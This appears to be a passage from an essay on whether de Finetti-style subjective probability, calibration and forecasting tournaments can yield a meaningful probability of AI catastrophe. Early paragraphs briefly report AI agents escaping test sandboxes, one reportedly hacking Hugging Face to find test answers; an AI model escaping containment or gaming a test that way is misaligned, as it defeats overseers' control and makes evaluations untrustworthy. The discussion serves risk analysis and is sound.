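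She could also count the incidents as one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and traces all four to tests built by the same outside partner, in which a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, whereas 9 of 43 runs in AISI's test is about one in five. Both figures could be accurate, because few of the 481 million transcripts would have given a model the opportunity to do anything similar.

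Counting is even harder when agents act together. Willison reports that in July 2026 one of OpenAI's models broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers. Suppose 1,200 copies of a model take such a test at the same time, and 700 of them join a similar attack. If each acts separately, this is a large sample, and Nora can be confident that an agent's as-if chance of joining is close to 58 per cent.

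But if the agents exchange messages, one agent's decision can influence the others. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents in the same group. By the variance formula for exchangeable trials, the share of N agents who join varies from group to group as much as it would among

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

separate agents. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 1,200 agents are worth about 92 separate ones. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two, and if they all do the same thing they are worth one. Nobody can estimate the correlation from a single group, but if the agents plan together, the attack is probably closer to one trial than to 1,200.

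Pólya's urn shows why the 700 could mislead Nora. If she knows nothing that distinguishes the agents, she may well judge them exchangeable within the group. They could be like tosses of a coin whose bias has a uniform distribution, or like draws from an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, with each agent that joins making the next more likely to join. She can't tell which from one group's record, but the predictions for a second group of 1,200 differ greatly. If the agents are like the coin, the second group will almost certainly have between 600 and 800 joiners. If they are like the urn, the second group starts with a new urn, and every number of joiners from 0 to 1,200 is equally probable.

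### From a bad act to a catastrophe

Nora asked about catastrophe, but these series record bad acts. To get from a rate of bad acts to a probability of catastrophe, she also needs a credence that such an act leads to catastrophe. At a rate of 3.1 per cent, a million runs would contain about 31,000 bad acts. If each independently had one chance in a billion of leading to catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 0.003 per cent. With one chance in a million, it would be about 3 per cent.

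She can't learn from Siren which figure is closer to the truth, because Anthropic put the weakened sandboxes inside a stronger one so that the agents could not harm real systems. The precaution was right, but it meant that no act in the test could lead to catastrophe, however dangerous the same act might be elsewhere. If she ran the million scenarios there, none of the 31,000 acts would cause a catastrophe, and she would learn nothing about the step she is missing.

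Real incidents could in principle have led to something worse. Anthropic's four incidents, AISI's one and the attack on Hugging Face make six, none of them catastrophic, so the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/8 that the next will be a catastrophe. Hardly anyone would believe that number, which depends more on the uniform μ than on the incidents. Most people would say that today's agents could not have ended civilization in any of these incidents. That judgement may be a very good one, but it is based on the agents' abilities and the defences around them rather than on a frequency.

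Anthropic's own assessments rely on judgements of this kind. Its *Risk Report* argues from a series of claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". For Mythos 5.2, the company's rating was "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating but writes that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes". De Finetti regarded every probability as a judgement, but he would have wanted to hear the reasons for it.

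A falling rate of bad acts doesn't guarantee that the risk is falling. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding ways out of a sandbox and can take more serious actions once outside. Mythos 5.2 used outside material about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5. If each such act were thirteen times as likely to lead to catastrophe, the risk per run would be about the same.

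## What if the catastrophe can happen only once?

Unlike a coin landing heads, human extinction can happen only once. Nora ignored this when she imagined a record of three catastrophes in ten technologies. If the first catastrophe had been human extinction, nobody would have been left to invent the remaining technologies or keep the record.

### At most one

Suppose Nora treats each coming year as a trial, and at most one of them can end in catastrophe. If the years are exchangeable for her, she has the same credence p in a catastrophe in each. Because the catastrophe can't happen twice, her credence that it happens in one of the first n years is np. This can't exceed 1, so p is at most 1/n. In an unending series that has to hold for every n, so p must be 0. If she gave each of the first hundred years 1 per cent, she would be certain of a catastrophe within that time, so she couldn't also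 give 1 per cent to the next year.

De Finetti's formula gives the same answer. Her credence that two given years both end in catastrophe is the average of θ² under the mixing distribution μ. Since the catastrophe can happen only once, this average is zero, so μ must put all its weight on θ = 0. The theorem therefore applies only to someone who has zero credence in a catastrophe in any particular year. Because de Finetti rejected countable additivity, he could still let her have credence 0.5 that the catastrophe happens in some year or other, but her credence that it happens within the next million years would be zero.

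If the series ends after N years, p can be as high as 1/N. The correlation between any two years is then −p/(1 − p), which is negative, so the series isn't extendible. Each safe year would also raise Nora's credence in a catastrophe the next year, whereas most people would expect a long safe record to make them worry less. Suppose N is 100 and p is 0.5 per cent, so her initial credence in a catastrophe at some point is 50 per cent. After n safe years, her credence in a catastrophe in the next year is p/(1 − np), which is 0.67 per cent after fifty years and 0.99 per cent after ninety-nine. She is like someone turning over the cards in a pack that may contain a joker, where each harmless card makes the joker slightly more likely to come next.

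If she instead recorded whether humans are extinct at the end of each year, the order of the records would matter, because "alive, then extinct" is possible and "extinct, then alive" is not.

### Years that nobody reaches

The usual repair is to ask a different question about each year: would it end in catastrophe if humanity reached it? The answer can be yes for any number of years, just as several bridges on a road can be too weak for a lorry that will fall through the first of them. An unending series of these conditional trials can be exchangeable, and the theorem then gives them an as-if chance θ. Humanity survives n years if the first n trials are all safe, so

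Cr(survival of n years) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ dμ(θ).

With a uniform μ, Nora's credence in surviving n years is 1/(n + 1), so she is as certain of an eventual catastrophe as Mr B was of an eventual head. Her credence in surviving a century is only about 1 per cent, which is a good reason not to use a uniform μ when each trial is a year. But other distributions lead to the same certainty if they put no weight on θ = 0 exactly. For any θ above zero, (1 − θ)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so her credence in survival tends to w, the weight that μ puts on θ = 0. The table gives her credences in survival for three distributions, all with a 1 per cent credence in a catastrophe in the first year.

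| Mixing distribution | 1 year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on θ = 0.01 | 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| Beta(1,99) | 99% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Half on θ = 0, half spread as Beta(1,49) | 99% | 66% | 52% | 50% |

Anyone who uses the repair must therefore either be certain of eventual catastrophe or have some credence that the risk is zero in every year. Many people would reject both, because they expect the risk to fall as we learn to control AI. If the chance is 1 per cent this year and halves every year after that, humanity has a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever. But then this year is more dangerous than next year, so the years aren't exchangeable.

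The repair also requires credences about trials that never take place. If the fifth year ends in extinction, nobody finds out whether the sixth would have too. Suppose Nora's μ is Beta(1,99). Her colleague Omar is certain that the chance of extinction is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third and so on, because precautions are slowly improving. His credence in surviving n years is 99/100 × 100/101 × …, which comes to 99/(99 + n), the same as Nora's.

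They therefore agree on how likely the catastrophe is in each year, and disagree only about the years after it. If the first year ended in catastrophe, Nora's credence that the second would have ended in one too would be 2/101, while Omar's would still be 1/101. With a coin, they could compare their predictions by watching the tosses after the first head, but if the catastrophe is extinction, nothing anyone could observe would favour Nora's fixed unknown chance over Omar's falling known one.

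### Who would settle the bet?

This is a serious problem for de Finetti if, as Berkovitz argues, he assigned probabilities only to verifiable events. The space agency could at least have built a second probe. On Berkovitz's reading, if people can verify either of two events but not both, as with a particle's position and momentum in quantum theory, there is no probability that both occur. "This year ends in extinction" and "next year would end in extinction" seem to be such a pair, so Nora would have no credence that both are true. This affects the repair directly, because the average of θ² in de Finetti's formula is supposed to be that credence.

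Even for a single year, Nora's credence in extinction is hard to measure. A ticket that pays £1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless whatever its owner believes, because nobody will be there to pay or collect. De Finetti's scoring rule doesn't help either. In Berkovitz's version, a penalty counts only if someone can verify the event. People could verify survival but not extinction, so Nora would receive a penalty only if she survived. That penalty would be the square of the credence in extinction she had named, so she would do best to name zero, even if she thought extinction almost certain.

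If extinction happens, it happens by some date. But AI catastrophe also includes permanent loss of human control, and many definitions of existential risk mention the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The 2026 post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that "permanent" means there is a time after which recovery never occurs. Nobody can confirm this at any date, because recovery might still come later. A recovery wouldn't settle the question either, because people might later lose control again permanently.

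A workable rule has to classify a future after a finite time. If it does so after a hundred years, events in the next hundred could show that the classification was wrong, so every such rule misclassifies some possible futures. The post also models futures as the outputs of computer programs. In this model, each halving of a rule's error requires about one more bit of information, which no computation or observation can supply.

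That is a stricter standard than a government needs. It could ask about a loss of control that lasts at least a century, and people could eventually check the answer. But this is a different event from permanent loss, and a loss that lasts at least a decade is different again. De Finetti likewise objected that no one could check the value of θ when it stood for the limit of an endless series.

### Martians, loans and early signs

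Perhaps an observer who isn't human could verify the outcome. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a Martian called Jill who learns all about Earth but would survive a catastrophe there. Jill and her neighbours could settle bets on human extinction. De Finetti accepted some highly idealized forms of verification, so such bets may be enough to make sense of a credence in extinction. But if humans died out this year, Jill couldn't observe whether they would otherwise have died out next year.

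She would need more planets for that. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) imagine a large set of Earth-like planets that face different hazards. If Jill could watch a thousand planets develop AI, she would have a real series, and θ could be the share that suffered a catastrophe. Nora has only one planet, and if she imagines the others, her μ will depend on what she imagines, as Ben's did with the second launch.

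Another solution is for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan's post (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human values has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth by then, which is the only thing anyone has to verify.

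Yudkowsky's credence is harder to infer from the bet. If money were equally useful to him on both dates and he had no other way to borrow, he would gain on average only if his credence in the end of the world were above 50 per cent. But the economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differs from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. Repaying double after thirteen years amounts to a real interest rate of about 5.5 per cent. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 at 2 per cent, he would owe about $129 if the world survived and nothing if it didn't, so the loan would be better for him than the bet, however pessimistic he was.

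Caplan's own credence hardly matters either, because his other investments would also be worthless if the world ended. He calls the bet primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent. Yudkowsky commented that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival.

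Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a similar bet with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. The debt doubles in less than four years, which is a real interest rate of at least 19 per cent a year. Few people would borrow at that rate unless they doubted they would have to repay, so the bet is better evidence of pessimism. But a pessimist who could get an ordinary loan should still have preferred it. Caplan adds that people who took such pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their last years. That would be reasonable only for someone close to certain of catastrophe, because a person with a credence of 20 per cent would probably survive with large debts.

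Even an ideal prepaid bet could reveal only Nora's credence in surviving to a given date. Omar has the same credence for every date, so these bets couldn't distinguish their views.

Bets on earlier events are easier to settle. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recommends finding an observable event that both sides agree must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources. Suppose Nora accepts that this must come first, and has credence 0.03 that it will happen by 2030. Her credence in an AI catastrophe by then can't coherently exceed 0.03. Ms A could hold her to the 0.03 with ordinary tickets, so this is progress, but it gives only an upper limit. To get a figure, Nora also needs a credence that catastrophe will follow the earlier event, and nobody could collect on a bet about that.

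In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 forecasters with excellent records to find useful early events. They produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk, and estimated how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which rewards skilled forecasters for predicting each other's judgements, since those can at least be checked. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of the method. In one, people scored reciprocally were about as accurate as people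 scored on what happened, and more accurate than people with neither incentive. The other concerned an outcome that nobody could observe, so it could demonstrate the procedure but not test its accuracy. This is a serious limitation, because forecasters who all made the same mistake about extinction would still get excellent scores.

### What survivors can infer

Suppose Nora uses the conditional trials despite these problems, and learns from safe years as she would from tails. She could not have observed a record that included human extinction, and some people think this makes a clean record misleading. Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe. They were writing mainly about natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

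Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which the probability of a huge eruption in a million years is 0.5, and the probability that humans survive one is 0.1. The chance of no eruption is then 50 per cent, the chance of an eruption that humans survive is 5 per cent, and the chance of extinction is 45 per cent. If humans survive, the probability that they find an eruption in their past is only 5/55, or 1/11, while the true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero. They conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

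Thomas replies that they have left out the evidence that people survived. Suppose humans have lived through eleven such periods and found traces of one eruption. For simplicity, let the chance of an eruption in each period be either 1/2 or 1/11. Surviving all eleven periods is about 281 times as probable if the chance is 1/11. Given that people survived, finding exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as probable if the chance is 1/2. Overall, the evidence favours 1/11 by a factor of about 72. The figure of 5.5 comes from considering only what survivors would find and ignoring how unlikely they were to survive if eruptions were so common.

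A familiar analogy makes the shadow seem more plausible. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, and learns nothing about the small ones. Thomas points out that they learn nothing because the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with what is in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish there, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. Human survival is evidence of safety in a similar way, because it is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one.

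Jill the Martian can obviously treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human called Jack could know everything she knows about Earth. He would also know that he is Jack, but Thomas sees no reason why that should change Jack's opinion about volcanoes.

Thomas admits that his analysis depends on disputed questions about how people should reason about their own place in the world. However, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches a similar conclusion from the self-sampling assumption, which tells people to reason as if they had been chosen at random from everyone who ever lives. In its example, the probability of surviving the Cold War was either 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Someone who initially found these equally credible, and then survived, should be only 1.1 per cent confident that the probability of survival was 1 per cent. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also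 defends the ordinary way of estimating such risks, though its author worries about having missed something, since so many clever people accept the shadow argument.

Thomas seems to be right, and his argument covers catastrophes that nobody survives. He compares the absence of any in our past to a coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row. So if Nora's conditional trials make sense, she can learn from years without a catastrophe in the usual way, though she won't learn much from only a few. With a Beta(1,99) prior, ten safe years lower her credence in a catastrophe in the next year from 1/100 to 1/110.

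The human species has a far longer record, of about 200,000 years. Thomas cites a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that this record is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. But they were estimating natural risks, and AI did not exist for nearly all of those years. To apply that record to AI, Nora would have to judge a year in the Stone Age exchangeable with next year.

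## Can people come to agree on the probability of a one-off event?

If Nora and Omar judged a coin's tosses exchangeable, and neither had ruled out any value of its as-if chance, a long record of tosses would bring their credences together wherever they had started. The probability they came to share would look much like a property of the coin. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe, so people would need another way to reach agreement about it. They could defer to whoever has forecast other events well, look for a physical model in which their initial opinions hardly affect the answer, or look for evidence strong enough to overrule those opinions.

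### Forecasters who expect to be right

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she says 30 per cent, and likewise for her other forecasts. The days don't have to be alike, and nobody has to ask what the "true" probability of rain was on any of them, so calibration looks promising for one-off events.

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making her next forecast must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run. Suppose she forecasts the probability of rain each day, and an inspector chooses which days to test. He can use any rule that decides about each day before anyone knows its weather. Let p be the proportion of rainy days among the first k he chooses, and π her average forecast for those days. If he never stops choosing days, she has credence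 1 that p − π tends to zero as k grows.

To see why, call the difference between the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) and her forecast her error. Her forecast is her expectation of the outcome given everything she knows the day before, including her earlier errors. So she expects each new error to average zero whatever the earlier ones were, which makes the errors uncorrelated for her. No error has a variance above 1/4, and p − π is the average of k of them, so her expectation of its square is

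E(p − π)² ≤ 1/(4k).

For a thousand test days, she expects a gap of about 0.016 at most. Dawid's theorem extends this to certainty about the limit.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that a coherent person who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes along expects to be calibrated on exchangeable events only if she considers them independent. For example, if the statistician who thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2 has to price a thousand tosses in advance, she prices them all at 50p, although she is almost certain that the proportion of heads will be far from a half. If she sees each toss before pricing the next, her prices soon approach 80p or 20p.

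The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because it holds for every coherent forecaster, however foolish her credences. Someone certain that coin tosses are independent, with credence 0.5 in heads on each, is also certain that she will be well calibrated, although no run of heads can ever change her credence for the next toss. Dawid concludes that she would be incoherent if she corrected her forecasts in light of her record, because she already had that record when she made her latest forecast. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that a coherent Bayesian may learn something about the sequence from her poor calibration, but will never change her method of inference because of it.

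Oakes (1985) proved that no set of initial credences guarantees calibration whatever happens. In a climate where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, every forecaster is badly calibrated, even those who have worked out the pattern. Dawid considered his own theorem, that a coherent forecaster must be certain she will be well calibrated in the long run, destructive for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster is so sure of her own performance.

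### Borrowing someone else's record

Nora can use another person's record without this difficulty. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of 3 per cent to each of 500 events, and 15 of them happened. The forecaster now gives 3 per cent to an AI catastrophe. If Nora judges the catastrophe exchangeable with those 500 events, a uniform mixing distribution gives her a credence of 16/502, or about 3.2 per cent, so she can roughly adopt the forecaster's number.

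But she then needs the swap test again, this time for a series of everything to which the forecaster ever gave 3 per cent, such as snow in April and a minister's resignation. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, imagines an excellent forecaster of elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would expect aliens because of that forecaster's record on elections. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further, criticizing long-run calibration as irrelevant to the probability of any event. That seems too strong for tomorrow's rain, since most people would sensibly prefer a forecaster with a good record on rain.

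A later theorem of Dawid's comes closer to producing agreement. As *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains, he considered forecasters who are calibrated on every subset of the data that a computer program could select. Two such forecasters must nearly agree on all but a finite number of events. Suppose they forecast rain each day, and one gave a probability at least 0.1 higher than the other's on infinitely many days. A program could select those days, and the frequency of rain on them would have to match both forecasters' averages, which is impossible.

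This result is remarkable because neither forecaster needs to judge the days exchangeable. However, it allows finitely many exceptions, and a single event can always be one of them. Two people could give almost identical forecasts of rain forever, pass all of these tests, and still give probabilities of AI catastrophe that differ by a factor of ten.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

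Forecasters with good records have tried to reach agreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated various risks to humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call it the best exercise of its kind they know of, give these figures for human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

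| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | too small to read off the chart | 0.38% | 1% |

The institute reports that few participants changed their minds, although it paid them for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

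Readers discussing the announcement noted that 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Another reader pointed to a survey of the public in which people who were asked for odds gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those who were asked for percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, who were more used to such numbers. Even a small fraction of that effect would matter, because the medians differ by only a factor of eight.

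The institute later checked whether the better forecasters had been on one side of the argument. Its follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with beliefs about the long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. So deferring to the better forecasters could not have settled the argument in 2022, and the first three years of results did not identify any forecasters the others should now rely on. More questions will resolve in 2030.

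The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, which had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a probability of 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3 per cent from 2022, which was for AI killing everyone.

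The panel's experts and superforecasters were much closer on a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. The superforecasters were the more pessimistic group here, so they do not give low probabilities to every alarming event.

### A hundred million forecasts

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent and another puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even very long track records on other questions might not help us choose between them, because overestimating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score.

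They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. A follower of de Finetti could read "true probability" as the credence of someone much better informed. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. Under the logarithmic rule, where the score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for F to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score. Under the Brier rule, each would have to answer about a trillion.

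To derive these numbers, let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. F and G differ on only a fraction ε of questions. On those, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic rule is of order ε, so its average over all questions is about ε², or 0.0001. The score on each question has a variance of about 0.1 due to luck, so the average score over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). This falls to the size of F's advantage only when N is of order 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million. Under the Brier rule, F's average advantage is only about ε³, so N has to be of order 1/ε⁶.

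The numbers are this large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores whenever the true probability was above 1 per cent, so most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About a thousand would be enough if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. So Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate when they call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable". An insurer with plenty of rare claims could detect it. But Nora would need a thousand rare events that she considered relevant to AI extinction, so she would again have to choose a reference class.

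Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasters towards higher probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. A forecaster who can't decide between 0.01 and 1 per cent therefore has a reason to choose the higher figure.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts partly because they let people track who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts, and Narayanan is one of the expert panel's co-authors. The dispute is about whether skill at predicting AI progress carries over to predicting extinction, and the tournament has so far produced no evidence that it does.

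### One spin of a wheel

A good model can lead people to agree on the probability of an event even when there is no record of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a burglar at two thirds. He has deduced that the burglar is searching six busts of Napoleon, one by one, for a jewel hidden in one of them. Anyone who accepts the deduction can get the same figure, but only if they treat the busts as equally likely to contain the jewel. With some physical models, people can reach the same probability while agreeing on much less beforehand.

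Suppose someone builds a wheel with alternating red and black bands, each 1/36 of a turn wide. She spins it once, notes which colour stops at the pointer, and burns the wheel. Before the spin, Nora thinks the wheel will travel between 10 and 30 turns, most probably about 20. Omar thinks it will travel between 40 and 80, most probably about 60. They disagree completely about the distance, but both will have a credence in red very close to 0.5.

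The mathematician Henri Poincaré analysed wheels like this around 1900. People call his approach the method of arbitrary functions, because almost any smooth function describing a person's credences about the distance gives nearly the same answer. The philosopher Jan von Plato has written about its history, and Michael Strevens and Wayne Myrvold have used it to explain why some probabilities seem objective.

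Suppose that a person's credence about the distance has a single peak and that its density never exceeds 0.1 per turn. Her credence that the wheel stops in any particular band on any particular turn is then at most 0.1 × 1/36, or about 0.0028. Now list the bands in order of distance and add up her credences in them, counting red as plus and black as minus. As the credences rise towards the peak, each term more than cancels the one before, so the running total is never larger than the latest term. The terms after the peak partly cancel each other in the same way, and what remains has the opposite sign. The whole sum is therefore no larger than the credence in a single band:

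|Cr(red) − Cr(black)| ≤ 0.1 × 1/36 ≈ 0.0028.

Since the two credences add up to 1, each differs from one half by only half the gap between them, so her credence in red is within 0.0014 of one half. Nora's credences only just meet the condition if they rise in a straight line from 10 turns to 20 and fall in a straight line to 30, and Omar's meet it easily. If the red bands were twice as wide as the black ones, both of them would have a credence of about two thirds in red, because the credence depends on how the wheel is painted and hardly at all on who is forecasting.

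This wheel is as unique as the space probe that an agency could launch only once. So the fact that an event will never be repeated doesn't by itself prevent people from agreeing on its probability. De Finetti could accept the whole argument, because it uses only credences about a distance that anyone could measure.

However, coherence alone doesn't produce the agreement. Someone who believed the operator could make the wheel stop on red would have coherent credences, but they would rise at every red band and fall at every black one, which would give them hundreds of peaks. A physicist who had measured the push accurately enough to predict the distance to within a hundredth of a turn would also fail the condition, because her density would be far above 0.1. Nora and Omar agree because neither knows or suspects anything so specific.

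### Does AI catastrophe have bands?

A model of AI catastrophe would work like the wheel only if the outcome switched between safe and catastrophic many times across the range of conditions that people find credible, and if the catastrophic share were about the same in every part of that range. Nobody has produced such a model that all sides accept.

Most arguments about AI have a simpler structure. Suppose the outcome depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI do what its developers intend, measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and catastrophe follows if the difficulty is above 7. This is like a wheel that has only two wide bands and turns at most once. If Nora's credences about the difficulty form a triangle that covers the whole scale and peaks at 2, her credence in catastrophe is 11 per cent. If Omar's triangle also covers the whole scale but peaks at 8, his is 39 per cent. Although both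 distributions have a single peak and allow for every value on the scale, Nora and Omar still disagree about the probability of catastrophe because they disagree about the difficulty.

Even if the outcome depends on accidents, such as whether a tired engineer notices a warning, people may still disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Their credences about such details might average out as they do for the wheel, but the share of accidents that end in catastrophe would presumably depend on the difficulty. If that share were one in a thousand at difficulty 2 and one in two at difficulty 9, averaging over the accidents would leave people disagreeing about the difficulty as before.

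The existing models don't go this far. Narayanan and Kapoor describe attempts to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. They consider the assumptions tenuous and point out that such estimates don't even address loss of control. Unlike a prediction of where a wheel will stop, an alarming forecast about AI may also change the outcome, by leading a government or a company to do something that makes the forecast wrong.

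### Two stories with the same beginning

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the 2026 post that recommended looking for early signs of a catastrophe, argues that ordinary evidence can't settle the probability of one when no model does. It calls a probability canonical if it stays much the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. Its example of a clash between frameworks is a dispute between Bostrom, who compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable about an approaching asteroid.

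The argument starts from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if AI will cause a catastrophe, divided by its probability if AI won't. According to the post, history so far fits a safe future and a doomed one equally well. The ratio is therefore about 1, and everyone keeps the odds they started with.

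The post argues that people can start with very different odds even if they average over many accounts of the future. It treats each framework as a programming language. An ideal reasoner gives more weight to accounts with shorter descriptions, and each extra bit of length halves the weight. Suppose that accounts with a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe are ten bits shorter than accounts with a 1 per cent risk in one language, and ten bits longer in another. A reasoner using the first language favours the high-risk accounts by 1,024 to 1, so her overall credence in catastrophe is about 90 per cent. A reasoner using the second has a credence of about 1 per cent. Adding moderate accounts need not help, because changing the language can change the weights of whole groups of accounts at once. The difference has a limit, which depends on the length of the program needed to translate one language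 into the other.

News may even move people's probabilities further apart. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws. Someone in one camp may conclude that AI's abilities are outrunning our control over it, while someone in the other may see a warning that will push governments to act in time. The post therefore recommends that people agree on which early signs must come before a catastrophe and, before checking for them, on whether each sign would raise or lower the probability.

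Two stories can be identical up to today and end differently, but that is not enough for the argument, because people who expect a catastrophe usually also expect certain things to happen on the way. If a doomed future means a 1 per cent risk every year and a safe one means no risk, then each year without a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 for doomed against safe. After a century the ratio is 0.37, and after a thousand years it is about 0.00004. The post's claim that a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out people's starting points is true only for an account that rules out a catastrophe in the first thousand years.

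People on different sides have also made different predictions about events other than catastrophes. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. That is a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in favour of the experts' view of how fast AI would improve. On three other AI benchmarks, the experts' probabilities for the actual results were between two and three and a half times the superforecasters'. We can't simply multiply these ratios, because fast progress in general would explain all four results.

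This evidence is about how quickly AI improves, which is only part of the disagreement about catastrophe, but it is still relevant. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of AI extinction by 2100 when they supposed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Quadrupling their median of 0.38 per cent gives about 1.5 per cent, half the experts' original figure. The experts might raise theirs as well.

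A reader similarly objected in a comment on the 2026 post that strong evidence is common, since both sides argue from claims about algorithms, economics and politics that people can investigate. The author replied that once two complete accounts predict the same history, the ratio between them is exactly 1. That is true by definition, but the author gives no reason to think that the accounts people actually hold all predict the same history, and the Olympiad forecasts suggest that they don't.

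### How strong the evidence has to be

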